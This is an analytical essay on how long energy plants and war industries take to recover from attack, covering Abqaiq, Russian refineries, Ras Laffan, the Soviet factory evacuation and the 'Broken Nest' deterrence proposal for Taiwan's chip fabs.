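Because the war was over, crews could clear a site and lay a pipeline without losing it to another attack. Kuwait could also pay for the work, spending millions of dollars a day with almost no oil to sell, because it owned large investments abroad. Ships could reach its ports once navies had swept the mines, although six supply ships were still waiting offshore in May. The world's five specialist firms all came from the United States or Canada, whose governments had just fought to return the fields to Kuwait.

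If Iraq had instead kept Kuwait and the Kuwaitis had blown up the wells, the UN embargo would have kept those firms and their equipment out and blocked the oil sales that could have paid for repairs. Coalition aircraft could also have bombed the pipelines and lagoons.

Iraq, as an occupier with its own oil industry, could probably still have put out the fires eventually, perhaps in the three or four years that Sultan had forecast. Santa Fe's president said that, apart from the people, the key ingredients had been "water and dirt", and the Chinese, Iranian and Kuwaiti teams showed that the work did not depend entirely on a few Texan companies. Iraq would have had more trouble with the gathering centres and refineries, which needed equipment that crews could not improvise in the desert.

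## How long do repairs take after modern strikes on energy plants?

After recent attacks on energy plants, repair time has depended more on the wait for specialised equipment than on the amount of damage, as it did at Kuwait's refineries. Drones and missiles cut Saudi Arabia's oil output by more than half in September 2019, and the country restored it in eleven days. In March 2026 Iranian missiles knocked out 17% of Qatar's capacity to liquefy natural gas, and the plant's owner expects repairs to take more than three years. Russia's oil refineries, which Ukraine has attacked since 2024, have often restarted within weeks, but some repairs take months.

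### Abqaiq, 2019

Crude oil comes out of the ground with gas and poisonous hydrogen sulphide dissolved in it, and tankers can't carry it safely until most of this is removed. Abqaiq, in eastern Saudi Arabia, is the world's largest plant for removing both. Oil flows first into round vessels called spheroids, where the pressure drops and much of the gas bubbles out. It then passes through tall columns that heat it and drive off most of the rest. In 2019 Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, sent about half of the country's oil through Abqaiq.

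On 14 September drones struck Abqaiq, and cruise missiles struck the processing plant at the Khurais oil field. The Houthi movement in Yemen claimed the attack, but the Saudi and American governments blamed Iran. The drones punctured spheroids and damaged several of the columns. Saudi Arabia lost 5.7 million barrels a day, 58% of its output and more than 5% of the world's supply.

Three days later the energy minister, Prince Abdulaziz bin Salman, announced that half of the lost output was back. Aramco reported reaching its earlier rate on 25 September. If output climbed in a straight line over the eleven days after the strike, the formula for lost output gives 0.58 × (0 + 11/2), or 3.2 days of normal production, about a tenth of a month. OPEC's monthly estimates imply a similar loss. Saudi output averaged about 1.3 million barrels a day less in September than in August, equal to four days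 of production.

Aramco could restore Abqaiq's earlier output without repairing the whole plant. Abqaiq could process about 7 million barrels a day but had been processing only 4.9 million, so almost a third of its capacity could stay out of use. Aramco also pumped more from offshore fields whose oil does not pass through Abqaiq. Customers noticed little because Saudi Arabia had roughly 180 million barrels in storage, enough to replace the lost output for a month.

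The damaged parts were also fairly simple. A spheroid is a steel shell, and welders can patch a hole in it. Aramco had its own stocks of spare parts, flew in more from the United States and Europe, and had thousands of employees and contractors working around the clock. Aramco is very rich and regularly builds and maintains plants of this kind, so few other companies could have done the same.

Output recovered in eleven days, but capacity may have taken as long as seven months. Some contractors told reporters that full repairs would take months, and the minister aimed to restore the country's full capacity of 12 million barrels a day by the end of November. Outsiders could not confirm that this capacity was back until April 2020, when Aramco produced about that much on a single day during a price war with Russia.

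### What breaks in a Russian refinery

Nobody attacked Abqaiq again while Aramco was repairing it. Ukraine, by contrast, has returned to the same Russian refineries again and again.

A refinery's distillation columns separate crude oil, but most of what comes out needs further processing before it can be sold as fuel. Crackers break heavy molecules into lighter ones, isomerisation units rearrange light molecules to make better petrol, and hydrotreaters remove sulphur.

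Vakulenko (2026) writes in *Russian Oil Sector Battered but Not Broken by Ukrainian Air Attacks* that distillation units are relatively easy to repair. Drones hit the Volgograd refinery on 13 and 14 August 2025, and it was fully working again by 25 August. Vakulenko (2025) points out in *Have Ukrainian Drones Really Knocked Out 38% of Russia’s Oil Refining Capacity?* that Russian refineries usually have more distillation capacity than their other units can use, so he expects a refinery that loses one of two identical columns to lose about 30% of its petrol output rather than half.

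Crackers, isomerisation units and hydrotreaters take longer to repair because they need imported parts. Over two decades, Western companies such as UOP and ABB had supplied technology and software to all 40 of Russia's biggest refineries, according to BusinessLIVE's *Russian oil refineries shudder under sanctions* (2024). ABB stopped taking new Russian orders after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. UOP's owner, Honeywell, said it had supplied nothing to two of the troubled refineries since February 2022.

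An accident at a Russian refinery shows how much sanctions alone can slow repairs. In January 2024 a compressor failed at Lukoil's refinery at Kstovo, east of Moscow, and none of the industry sources in the BusinessLIVE report blamed a drone. Lukoil might have fixed it in a couple of weeks before the war, but the Carnegie Endowment (2024), a think tank, warned that the repair could now take several months, although gas compressors are not particularly complicated machines. Lukoil turned to Chinese companies, and Mind's *Russia cannot repair equipment at damaged refineries due to sanctions* cites one source who thought the whole unit had to be replaced. Partsvania, in *How Ukraine’s Campaign Against Refineries Is Reshaping Russia’s War Economy*, reports that repairs across the industry that once took weeks were taking months in 2026. He blames roundabout supply routes, poorer substitutes and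 the lack of help from the original makers.

In 2020 the Moscow refinery's owner replaced several older units with two large integrated ones, built close together. Drones hit one on 12 June 2026 and the other on 18 June, leaving the refinery with few other units to rely on. Industry sources expected it to stay shut for at least six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Moscow Oil Refinery Unlikely to Resume Production Until 2027* (2026). Another strike on a Moscow refinery in September must have made it harder to reopen even by then.

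Attacks on storage tanks did much less lasting harm, although the fires looked worse. In the spring of 2026 Ukraine hit 16 of the 54 tanks at the Baltic port of Ust-Luga, severely damaging only five, and stopped oil shipments for two weeks. By late April Russia was exporting more crude by sea than its average for the previous three years, partly because its refineries could not use the crude.

### Repairs between strikes

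Pauses in Ukraine's drone campaign are the best evidence of how fast Russia can repair its refineries. In October 2025, the International Energy Agency forecast that drone damage would hold back refining until at least the middle of 2026, according to Rigzone's *IEA Sees Drone Strikes Suppressing Russia Refinery Runs to Mid-2026*. Ukraine paused its strikes in January, and when it resumed in mid-March it first targeted export terminals. By the end of March, Russia was refining about 5.2 million barrels a day. Its usual rate was at most about 5.4 million (270 million tonnes a year), so refining had almost recovered months ahead of the forecast.

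Donald Trump announced an energy ceasefire on 11 October 2026. Neither side acknowledged agreeing to it, but Ukrainian strikes eased for about two weeks. At the end of October, Russia was processing more than 700,000 tonnes of crude a day, about 95% of the usual rate, according to the Jerusalem Post's *Drone attacks nearly halve Russia's November oil refining, sources say*.

These rebounds may have come before crews had repaired everything. Russia's refineries have a nominal capacity of 327 million tonnes a year, of which more than 50 million normally stood idle, and managers could send crude to that spare capacity, as the Romanians did at Ploiești in 1943. Damaged refineries also sometimes make lower-grade fuel. Even so, most of the industry clearly needed weeks without strikes, rather than years, to recover.

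Ukraine has mostly kept Russia from repairing its refineries undisturbed. Aris (2026), in *Ukraine's refinery strikes settle into a routine of damage, repair and restart*, reports that the Perm refinery lost over a third of its distillation capacity at the end of July, within days of a strike that analysts thought might close the Ryazan refinery for two weeks. Drones had already hit Ryazan 15 times by early summer. Each emergency shutdown and restart weakens the equipment by cooling and reheating it, and hurried repairs weaken it further. Voloshin (2026), in *Running on empty*, judged in August that repairs were falling behind new damage.

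Wear of this kind may partly explain why the same number of attacks now does more harm. Vakulenko counts 26 attacks on refineries in August and September 2025 and 26 in April and May 2026. Refining fell by up to 9% in the first period and up to 13% in the second. But he also reports that more drones were getting through in 2026 and that one large refinery had brought forward construction work that cut its output.

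The race between repairs and new strikes resembles the one at Leuna in 1944, where crews restarted the plant after each raid at lower output than before. Ukraine's drones carry far less explosive than a fleet of heavy bombers, but Ukraine can send them almost every night. Vakulenko reports that one Ukrainian company was making about 100 long-range drones a day by June 2026 and that around 10% reached their targets.

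### How much refining capacity has Russia lost?

Published estimates of the damage to Russian refining differ widely. In August 2026 Vakulenko estimated that refining had fallen by 25–28%, while the commentator Vyacheslav Shiryaev said 65–70% of it was out of action. Meduza's *Is Russia’s fuel crisis a temporary squeeze* (2026) covers their debate, in which Shiryaev argued that optimistic estimates help prolong the war. In early October Ukraine claimed to have knocked out over half of Russia's refining capacity, according to ABC News' *Ukraine says attacks knocked out over half of Russia's oil refining capacity* (2026).

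Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. Four figures for November 2026 alone run from 24% to over 60%, and all of them could be correct:

| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| over 60% | design capacity of the refineries that Ukraine attacked |
| 54% | nominal capacity of the refineries that the attacks disrupted |
| 45% | fall in daily crude processing from late October to mid-November |
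| 24% | fall in average daily crude processing from October to November |

The first and last figures come from RBC-Ukraine's *Ukraine’s strikes on refineries revert Russian oil refining to past levels*, which cites Bloomberg for the first and estimates by the analytics firm Kpler for the last. The middle two come from the Jerusalem Post's report. Adding up the capacity of every refinery hit is the least useful method, because it counts a plant that lost one unit for a week as if it had lost everything. By July, according to Aris, Ukraine had hit all 30 of Russia's major refineries, so this method could have given 100%. A weakness of the 45% figure is that it starts from the end of October, when refineries had just had two weeks to recover.

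Kpler's monthly averages are the safest guide, though Russia has classified nearly all its oil data, so any outside estimate may be fairly inaccurate. Kpler estimates that Russia refined 3.2 million barrels a day in November, a level last seen in 1998–99. That was about 59% of the usual rate, so Russia lost roughly 0.4 months of normal output that month. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Tries to Keep Fuel Flowing* reports that Ukrainian military intelligence has claimed a fall of 55.4% since January. This looks too high, because Kpler's figure for November is only about 38% below the rate in late March.

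Russia made 2.5 million tonnes of petrol in November, down from 3.4 million in October, according to Meduza's *Russia’s gasoline output fell by a quarter in November* (2026). November demand is usually no more than 3.1 million tonnes. Russia imported about half a million tonnes of fuel, mostly petrol, which should have nearly covered the gap. But the share of filling stations with petrol in stock still fell from 90% to 49% in under three weeks.

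### Ras Laffan, 2026

Liquefied natural gas, or LNG, is gas that a plant has cooled to about minus 162°C, so that it shrinks to a six-hundredth of its volume and fits into a tanker. Each production line, called a train, removes impurities from the gas and then chills it. Ras Laffan, on the coast of Qatar, has 14 trains that can make about 77 million tonnes a year, roughly a fifth of the world's supply. (It also supplies helium that fabs use.)

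Iranian missiles hit the site on 19 March 2026, during a war that had begun in late February. They damaged two LNG trains with a combined capacity of 12.8 million tonnes a year, or 17% of the total. They also damaged part of a gas-to-liquids plant, which turns natural gas into diesel and similar products. QatarEnergy, the state company that runs the site, first expected the LNG repairs to take three to five years.

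QatarEnergy's chief executive, Saad al-Kaabi, gave a narrower forecast on 5 December. He told an interviewer that repairs would now take closer to three years and that the trains would be producing again between mid- and late 2029 (Varghese, 2026, *First North Field East LNG train due in first half of '27*). *QatarEnergy's damaged facilities to be back online ahead of schedule* (Cabral, 2026) gives only the earlier date. "Ahead of schedule" is generous, because mid-2029 is 39 months after the attack and the end of 2029 is 45 months after it, both within the original range.

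A damaged train makes nothing until it restarts, so the loss is the share of output stopped multiplied by the length of the outage. If both trains restart in mid-2029, after 39 months, the loss is 0.17 × 39, or about 6.6 months of the whole plant's normal output. If they restart at the end of 2029, it is 7.7 months. The original forecast implied a loss of 6 to 10 months. Even 6 months is more than forty times the loss at Abqaiq, where the attack stopped a share of output more than three times as large.

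Forecasts made soon after an attack can be badly wrong, as those for Kuwait's oil fires were. QatarEnergy has already moved its repair estimate towards the short end of its original range. But it has had nearly nine months to inspect the damage and place orders, so its new dates deserve more trust than early forecasts do.

Qatar will probably have replacement capacity before the repairs end. It expects the first train of a large expansion next to the existing plant to start in the first half of 2027. Each new train is designed to make about 8 million tonnes a year. Two would more than replace the damaged pair, but Qatar would still have less gas to sell than it had planned.

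### Damage and blockade

Most of the gas that Qatar failed to export in 2026 would have come from liquefaction trains that no missile had hit. Every cargo has to leave the Persian Gulf through the Strait of Hormuz, and the war closed the strait to nearly all LNG tankers. A plant with no ships to load soon fills its storage tanks and has to stop.

Strategic Energy Map's *Ras Laffan LNG* puts Qatar's exports from April to September almost 90% below the same months of 2025, a loss of about 5.4 months of normal exports. The damaged trains can account for at most 17% of six months' exports, or about one month. The blockade therefore reduced exports by more than four times as much as the missile damage did over that period. Total losses from the damage will catch up only because the damage will last much longer than the blockade.

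The two losses also overlap. While the strait stays shut, gas from the damaged trains could not be exported anyway, so the damage adds little to the loss. If the blockade had lasted exactly nine months and then ended completely, the damage would add about 0.17 × 30, or 5.1 months of lost output, rather than 6.6.

The undamaged trains could restart quickly because nothing in them needed replacing. In June a person with knowledge of the matter told Reuters that the trains could reach full output within a month (gCaptain, *QatarEnergy Ready to Restart LNG Output, Reach Current Capacity in One Month*, 2026). Operators had kept three or four trains running at low rates to make the restart easier. A train that has warmed up takes longer to restart because operators must cool it slowly so that its metal doesn't crack as it shrinks.

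Restarting a plant still carries risks. In June, an explosion at Barzan, another gas plant at Ras Laffan, killed at least 13 workers two days after a restart began.

The same month, Qatar's prime minister predicted normal LNG production within a "few weeks", according to Egypt Independent's *Qatar to resume normal LNG production "within a few weeks"* (2026). He must have meant only the undamaged trains. The forecast failed even for those, though their machinery was not the cause. On 7 July an attack set a Qatari LNG tanker on fire near the strait, and Qatar largely stopped exporting again. By late September, deliveries had recovered to about a third of their pre-war level. Kaabi still said that month that the undamaged trains could restart within a couple of weeks of the strait reopening.

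### Why a single part can set the pace

Across these attacks, the share of output lost is a poor guide to how long recovery takes:

| Attack | Lost at first | Recovery time | What probably set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abqaiq, 2019 | 58% of Saudi oil output | 11 days to the earlier output | patching vessels and rerouting oil |
| Volgograd refinery, August 2025 | unknown | 11 days to full operation | repairs on site |
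| Moscow refinery, June 2026 | all output | at least 6 months to restart (forecast) | large units with no backup, scarce Western parts |
| Ras Laffan gas-to-liquids plant, 2026 | part of the plant | about 9 months to restart (forecast) | mechanical repairs |
| Ras Laffan LNG trains, 2026 | 17% of LNG capacity | 39–45 months to restart (forecast) | machines made to order |

A production line can't run until its last essential part is in place. If the replacement parts take t1, t2 and so on up to tn months to arrive, then

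restart time ≈ the longest of t1, t2, ..., tn + time to install and test

If an attack ruins a hundred parts of one line, and ninety-nine replacements arrive within a month but the last takes two years, the line stays shut for at least two years. If the attack had ruined twice as many of the ordinary parts, repairs would have taken more labour, but crews would probably have finished that work long before the last part arrived.

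In the remarks that Varghese reports, Kaabi did not say which part is holding up the LNG repairs. The most likely candidates are the main heat exchanger, the compressors and the gas turbines that drive them. The exchanger is a tower filled with many kilometres of thin tubing, and very few companies can make one of that size. By 2025, manufacturers of large gas turbines had orders booked years ahead. QatarEnergy has money and experienced contractors, as Aramco did in 2019, but these cannot get such a machine built in a month.

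The gas-to-liquids plant is a useful comparison because the same missiles hit the same site, and the same company managed the repairs. Workers had finished the plant's mechanical repairs by early December, and Kaabi expected it to restart within weeks. The comparison isn't conclusive, because the plant's damage may have been lighter, but it suggests that the war and local conditions can't explain most of the three-year wait for the LNG trains.

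The amount of damage may explain part of the delay in repairing the LNG trains. They may be so badly wrecked that QatarEnergy is practically rebuilding them, and a completely new train usually takes four or five years from contract to production. But builders of a new train also spend much of that time waiting for the same made-to-order machines. The blockade may add to the delay, because an exchanger weighing hundreds of tonnes would normally arrive by sea, through the same strait.

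Additional damage delays repairs more once spare parts or repair crews run out. A refinery that loses one compressor can take another from a warehouse or a sister plant. If fifteen refineries need compressors at the same time, they compete for the same few suppliers, and sanctions make the wait longer.

How long repairs take depends a lot on choices that owners make before any attack. Aramco had paid for vessels, columns and parts that it did not normally need, which looked wasteful until its plants were attacked in September 2019. The Moscow refinery's owner chose two big, efficient units over several small ones. That made sense in peacetime, but it meant that two strikes six days apart were enough to shut the plant.

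## Can a threatened industry be moved out of reach?

The Soviet Union moved more than 1,500 industrial enterprises out of the path of the German army in 1941 and 1942. Weapons output fell sharply while the machines were in transit, then passed its old level within months. This recovery was possible because Soviet railways could reach large, partly empty factories beyond the range of German bombers. But many of the skilled workers never reached the new sites.

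### Improvising the move

Before the war, Soviet doctrine held that the Red Army would stop any invader at the frontier. According to Harrison's *Barbarossa* (1992), suggesting otherwise had become treasonous, so nobody had prepared vital factories for evacuation. *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance*, from the Stockholm School of Economics, mentions earlier plans to relocate important factories that were near the border, but these were little use against an invasion that reached Leningrad and eastern Ukraine within months.

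Stalin acted quickly after the Germans invaded on 22 June 1941. On the second day, according to the economic historian Mark Harrison's *Industry and the Economy* (2008), he told the managers of the Kirov tank factory in Leningrad to look into moving to the Urals. On the third day he ordered the country's main rolling mill for tank armour moved out of Mariupol, on the southern coast of Ukraine, and set up the Evacuation Council, which decided what would move and where.

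Defence plants and their workers had the highest priority for evacuation, according to Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Wartime Evacuation of Soviet Civilians, 1941-1943*. But troop trains went first, and evacuation trains sometimes waited on sidings for days. At Mariupol, managers gave priority to the machines that would be hardest to replace, including a 2,300-tonne press. The armour mill alone needed 800 railway wagons. In the Moscow region, where there was more time, managers took almost everything worth transporting.

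The Kirov factory's diesel engine shop was the first part of the tank industry to move, and Ermolov (2010), in *Evacuation of Factories of Armor Industry in 1941*, considers its evacuation the best organised. The order came on 5 July 1941. Crews loaded all the machines from each section onto the same train, and by 23 July sixteen trains had left with 1,022 machines and 3,260 employees. All had reached Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, by 15 August. Even so, the shop made only 204 of the 500 engines planned for the rest of the year.

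The government put off moving the rest of the Kirov factory until 26 August. Three days later, German troops cut the last railway out of Leningrad. Machines then had to cross Lake Ladoga by boat, and after the lake froze, most of the remaining shipments waited until the following summer.

Negligence alone does not explain the waiting, because moving a factory too early stopped weapons production when the army needed it most and damaged morale. But waiting too long risked losing everything.

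### How much moved

The usual count of evacuated enterprises is 1,523, but historians disagree about how many of them count as defence plants. *The Modern Russian Historiography of the Evacuation of Industry during the Great Patriotic War* (2020), Potemkina and Klimanov's review of Russian research, cites one historian who puts the number at 1,360. A twelve-volume history of the war lists only 412 under the five ministries responsible for aircraft, tanks, guns, ammunition and mortars. The figure of 1,360 probably includes steelworks, chemical plants and other suppliers.

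Estimates of the number of enterprises evacuated to the Urals range from 667 to 830. Part of the gap arises because the lower figure covers only the summer and autumn of 1941, while the higher one runs to the autumn of 1942 and includes a smaller second wave of evacuation. A more basic problem, according to Potemkina and Klimanov, is that researchers often fail to distinguish evacuated enterprises from evacuated equipment. A trainload of lathes that ended up in another enterprise's workshop may count as a factory in one list and not in another.

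Historians also differ on how many enterprises restarted. One gives 1,200 by the middle of 1942, without citing a source, and another gives more than 1,300. If 1,523 were moved, between one in seven and one in five had not restarted.

The railways carried about a million wagonloads, and Harrison roughly estimates that up to an eighth of all Soviet industrial assets moved. Between 17 and 25 million civilians also went east, a wide range because many fled without registering.

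### From Kharkov to Nizhny Tagil

Factory No. 183 in Kharkov, in eastern Ukraine, built the T-34, the main Soviet medium tank. In 1940 it employed 17,988 workers and 3,591 engineers and technicians. On 12 September 1941, with the Soviet armies around Kyiv about to be surrounded, the government ordered the factory to move to Nizhny Tagil in the Urals. A railway wagon works there made its own steel and had large halls with no machines installed yet.

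The plan was meant to keep production almost uninterrupted. Half of the machines and workers would leave by 10 November, while the other half stayed and built at least seven tanks a day. The second half would leave only once the first was producing in Nizhny Tagil. The orders specified how many wagons each factory needed and called for new housing for 40,000 people.

The front moved too fast for the two-stage plan, so on 4 October the government dropped it and ordered the factory to remove everything by 15 October. The tank industry's minister passed on the order on 7 October, which left nine days. German troops entered Kharkov on 25 October.

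According to reports written just after the last trains left, the factory had saved practically all its equipment except boilers, cranes, compressors and the like. Ermolov found that this was too optimistic. The original plan was for 2,100 wagons from No. 183 alone, but only about 1,500 wagons of equipment reached Nizhny Tagil from all the evacuated plants. On 30 December, 320 wagons from No. 183 were still missing.

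The factory lost a larger share of its people. Only 2,859 workers moved, about 16% of the 1940 workforce, along with 1,456 engineers and technicians, about 41%. Workers from other factories and 900 labour conscripts from Moscow filled some of the gaps. By the end of February the builders had provided housing for only 20,000 people, much of it in dugouts. Many of the dugouts flooded in the spring, and some of the staff ran away.

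On 8 December, factory No. 183 assembled its first 25 tanks in Nizhny Tagil, using parts brought from Kharkov. This was much easier than making new parts. Harrison writes that the Kharkov tractor factory was delivering tanks again after seven weeks, but he may mean No. 183. The government had ordered the tractor factory's machines to be split among five other plants, and 8 December was about seven weeks after the evacuation.

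The government expected a very fast recovery. Tank Archives' *Order of the People's Commissariat of Defense #80-Mss* (2019) gives a target of 430 T-34s from the factory in January 1942. The director had probably hurried to unload the machines without working out where each should stand. He lost his job in February because of production problems. Under his replacement, Isaak Zaltsman, monthly output passed the Kharkov level in March.

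The factory therefore took about five months to return to its old monthly output. If it made nothing for two months and then output rose steadily for three, it lost three and a half months of normal production (2 + 3/2). The true loss may have been somewhat higher, since the December tanks used up parts the factory had already made.

Some other tank plants did worse. Factory No. 174 went from Leningrad to Orenburg, near Kazakhstan, but the government moved it again, to Omsk in Siberia, before it had finished unloading. It started production in June 1942 and made 110 tanks that December, less than half the planned number.

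### The fall and recovery in output

In the last quarter of 1941, Soviet factories made barely 1,000 aircraft a month, down from more than 2,200 in the previous quarter. The shortfall over those last three months equalled about 1.6 months of production at the earlier rate. Monthly output of medium and heavy tanks fell from 540 to 400. Harrison attributes much of the fall to the number of factories in transit, but shortages of metal, fuel and power also held back production.

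Annual totals hide this dip, because output had risen quickly before it. Harrison (2000), in *Industrial mobilisation for World War II*, gives these figures, in thousands:

| Year | Soviet tanks and self-propelled guns | Soviet combat aircraft | German tanks and self-propelled guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940 | 2.8 | 8.3 | 2.2 |
| 1941 | 6.6 | 12.4 | 3.8 |
| 1942 | 24.7 | 21.7 | 6.2 |
| 1943 | 24.0 | 29.9 | 10.7 |
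| 1944 | 29.0 | 33.2 | 18.3 |

By the last quarter of 1942, Soviet war production as a whole was within 5% of its wartime peak.

Heavy industry had no such recovery in 1942. Coal mines cannot be moved, and blast furnaces are almost as immovable. Between the first and second halves of 1941, supplies of coal and electricity fell by a third, and supplies of iron and steel by as much as half. These losses came mainly from the German advance. Stalin had ordered the destruction of installations and stocks that could not be moved, so the retreating Soviets combined evacuation with scorched earth.

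### What produced the recovery?

Evacuated enterprises made more than half of the aviation and tank industries' output in the first half of 1942, and at least a third of the armaments industry's, according to one historian in Potemkina and Klimanov's review. Those shares are large, given that the evacuation moved at most an eighth of Soviet industrial assets, but they probably overstate the evacuated machines' contribution. In Nizhny Tagil, machine tools from Kharkov stood in the wagon works' halls and used its steel. Ermolov credits the tank industry's recovery to the host factories' capacity and to changes in how the plants made tanks.

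Some eastern factories had begun preparing before the war. The tractor works at Chelyabinsk, which later took in the Kirov factory from Leningrad, was already getting ready to build heavy tanks. It made 514 tanks in 1941, 73 of them in the third quarter, before most of the Kirov machines could have arrived.

Factories that never moved also contributed a lot. Under the January 1942 targets, the Stalingrad tractor factory was to build 308 T-34s and Factory No. 112, a converted shipyard at Gorky, east of Moscow, was to build 250, together 56% of the planned 988. Their actual share was probably higher, given the trouble at Nizhny Tagil. Harrison ranks the conversion of civilian industry alongside evacuation as one of the two most important economic measures of 1941. Managers could often follow their factories' prewar plans for wartime production, but they had to improvise the evacuation.

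Soviet factories also became more productive. In engineering and metalworking, value added per hour of work was 82% higher in 1942 than in 1940. Harrison attributes the Soviet lead over Germany to mass production, with long runs of a few standard weapons. This helps explain how tank output nearly quadrupled in a year when the country had lost so much of its industry.

Allied aid supplied about 5% of the Soviet economy's resources in 1942 and 10% in each of the next two years. It came too late to explain much of the recovery in weapons output in early 1942, but it helped sustain it. Harrison believes the economy was near collapse in 1942 and could have kept up the war effort for only a few more months without the later victories and growing aid.

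We can't give each cause a percentage, because the causes depended on one another. Ermolov judges that without the evacuated machines and staff, the Soviet Union would have made far fewer tanks, and worse ones. That seems right for 1942, when there was no time to build replacements. But the same machines would have produced much less if they had arrived at empty fields.

### Why it was possible

Nizhny Tagil lies more than 1,500 kilometres from Kharkov, well beyond the reach of German bombers. Germany had no such refuge in 1944. But the farther east a train went, the longer the railways had to wait to reuse its wagons. A shorter move risked a second evacuation. The Stalingrad tractor factory had received some of Kharkov's machines, and by the autumn of 1942 it was a battlefield.

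Ordinary machine tools were also easier to relocate than large presses. A workshop can bolt a lathe to a new floor and start using it, even if some of the old factory's other machines never arrive. At Chelyabinsk, managers installed machine tools in unfinished buildings, sometimes without concrete foundations. Ministries replaced some of their losses by taking unidentified equipment from the railways, which would have been little use if every machine had been specific to one plant. Vasilii Emel'ianov, a defence industry official, recalled that installing a large press at Chelyabinsk would normally have taken four to six months, but crews who slept beside it finished in two weeks.

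Experienced people were harder to replace than lathes. The tank industry filled the gaps in its workforce almost entirely with unskilled recruits. This worked because mass production splits a job into simple, repeated tasks, and because the engineers who could organise those tasks were more likely than the workers to have been evacuated. Elsewhere, some evacuated factories were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had nobody to run the machines.

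### Coercion and human cost

The state could order people to move, conscript labour and punish those who left their jobs. Average hours in industry rose from 48 a week before the invasion to about 55 in 1942. But prisoners did little of the factory work. Of the 853,000 workers mobilised into the defence industry in 1942, only 68,000 were forced labourers under the security police, which more often used prisoners in construction, logging and mining. Goldman and Filtzer's history of the home front, reviewed in Australian Book Review's *Fortress Dark and Stern*, stresses a spirit of mass mobilisation but accepts that repression played a part. Both were probably necessary, since patriotism alone would not have kept every worker in a job that meant living in a flooded dugout.

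The government also relied on coercion to supply food. The collective farms let it take grain for soldiers and war workers first and leave the peasants with the rest. Harrison estimates that at least 2,000 civilians died prematurely on an average day in 1942. These deaths were concentrated in besieged Leningrad and the labour camps, where about one prisoner in five died that year, and most were not a direct result of the evacuation. But moving the arms industry to regions without enough housing, food or power added to the hardship.

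In October 1941 the Soviet government planned to fly 10,500 factory workers out of Leningrad, nearly all of them from its tank industry. Stalin had been reluctant to let other civilians leave as the Germans approached, because he did not want to signal a retreat, and about a million people died in the city.

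## Will people destroy their own industry?

Soviet crews plugged the oil wells at Maikop before they left. In March 1945, Hitler ordered Germans to destroy their own industry, but most of those who received the order evaded it. The best-known plan for using Taiwan's fabs to deter an invasion requires Taiwanese people to destroy them, and Beijing to believe that they would. The plan cites a comparable threat that Sweden made in 1939, but Sweden's continued deliveries of iron ore better explain why Germany left it alone.

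### What "Broken Nest" proposes

McKinney and Harris think China could probably conquer Taiwan even if the United States intervened. A Chinese analyst with navy connections told them that China aimed to complete an invasion in 14 hours and expected the United States and Japan to need 24 hours to respond. Since defence might fail, McKinney and Harris want to make the island not worth taking. Their title comes from a Chinese proverb that no egg can stay whole beneath a broken nest.

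"Broken Nest: Deterring China from Invading Taiwan" proposes threatening to destroy TSMC's factories if China invades. Because China made only 6% of the chips it used in 2020, the paper argues, losing those factories would stall its high-tech industries during the war and hurt them for years afterwards. The paper also proposes missile attacks on chip factories in mainland China, sanctions, guerrilla resistance, and perhaps American consent to nuclear weapons for Japan, South Korea and Australia. It acknowledges that none of these punishments would be enough alone. It also recommends that Washington state clearly that it has no plans to support Taiwanese independence, so that Beijing has less to lose by waiting.

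A threat by Taiwan to destroy its chip factories might prevent a war. But once an invasion has begun, the threat has failed, and carrying it out would destroy Taiwan's main industry without saving the island. China's leaders can work this out too, so they may not believe the threat. McKinney and Harris suggest setting up an automatic mechanism to start the destruction once an invasion is confirmed, and having Taiwan's leaders say publicly that they would never let an enemy capture the industry.

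The proposal doesn't explain how the mechanism would work. Somebody would have to confirm the invasion, and TSMC would have to accept the arrangement in peacetime. A false alarm might destroy the industry if nobody could stop the mechanism, but if somebody had the power to stop it, Beijing could hope that they would use it.

### Sweden's threat and Sweden's ore

McKinney and Harris cite a 1960 article by Gunnar Hägglöf, a Swedish wartime trade negotiator, as their source for Sweden's threat against its own iron mines. Taipei Times columnist Michael Turton looked up the article. In it, Hägglöf recalled telling German delegates several times in the autumn of 1939 that Sweden could not destroy the mines quickly but could blow up the "indispensable power stations" in a moment.

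The Germans did hear a threat, though it concerned the mines' electricity supply. Hägglöf's remark doesn't show that anyone had laid charges or received orders to use them. According to Turton, Hägglöf never claimed that the warning had any effect, and thought Sweden escaped invasion between 1940 and 1942 because Hitler's attention was elsewhere.

Turton says Germany could have easily repaired a couple of power stations. That is probably too dismissive, because large generators take a long time to replace. German officers took the weakness seriously enough that in February 1940 they planned to sabotage the mines, railways and power supply themselves if Allied troops landed in Norway and headed for the ore. Hitler stopped the plan because he feared it would reveal his coming invasion of Norway (Gilmour 2025, *Justifiable caution*).

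Germany had good reason to fear losing the ore. The economic historian Martin Fritz, in *German-Swedish Economic Relations during World War II*, gives these figures for Germany's supply, in millions of tons of iron content (the shares follow from his totals):

| Year | From Sweden | Total | Swedish share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 6.2 | 15.1 | 41% |
| 1940 | 5.3 | 13.4 | 40% |
| 1941 | 5.0 | 18.7 | 27% |
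| 1942 | 4.2 | 18.2 | 23% |
| 1943 | 5.6 | 20.3 | 27% |
| 1944 | 2.6 | 11.0 | 24% |

Hägglöf thought Sweden mattered less to Germany once the Germans had captured the French mines. Sweden's share of Germany's ore supply did fall, but the tonnage fell much less until 1944. Arms makers needed some of the Swedish ore for high-quality steel because it was very low in phosphorus, and German officials considered it irreplaceable. Swedish ore was also rich in iron, which saved Germany about two million tons of coal a year.

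But Germany could get all this without invading. When it attacked Norway in April 1940, it told Sweden that pro-German neutrality and full deliveries were the "sole road to preservation of its independence". Gilmour finds no evidence of a German plan to invade Sweden that year. Military threats got Germany what it wanted and left its divisions free to attack France.

A German naval study from around the turn of 1939–40 points to the same conclusion. According to the historian Carl-Axel Gemzell's *Tysk militär planläggning under det andra världskriget*, the study considered a landing in Sweden if political and economic pressure failed and Germany's supply of raw materials was in danger. Regular deliveries removed that reason to invade. The study was only six pages long and very preliminary. It favoured landings in the far south, more than a thousand kilometres from the main mines in Lapland,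 so the Swedes would have had plenty of time to blow up the power stations.

Sweden depended on the trade too. Before the war it had bought 70% of its coal and coke from Britain and Poland, and after April 1940 Germany controlled nearly all of its supply. Fritz calls the relationship an "economic symbiosis". Hägglöf's warning may have made a peaceful bargain look better to Berlin, but the bargain itself probably mattered more.

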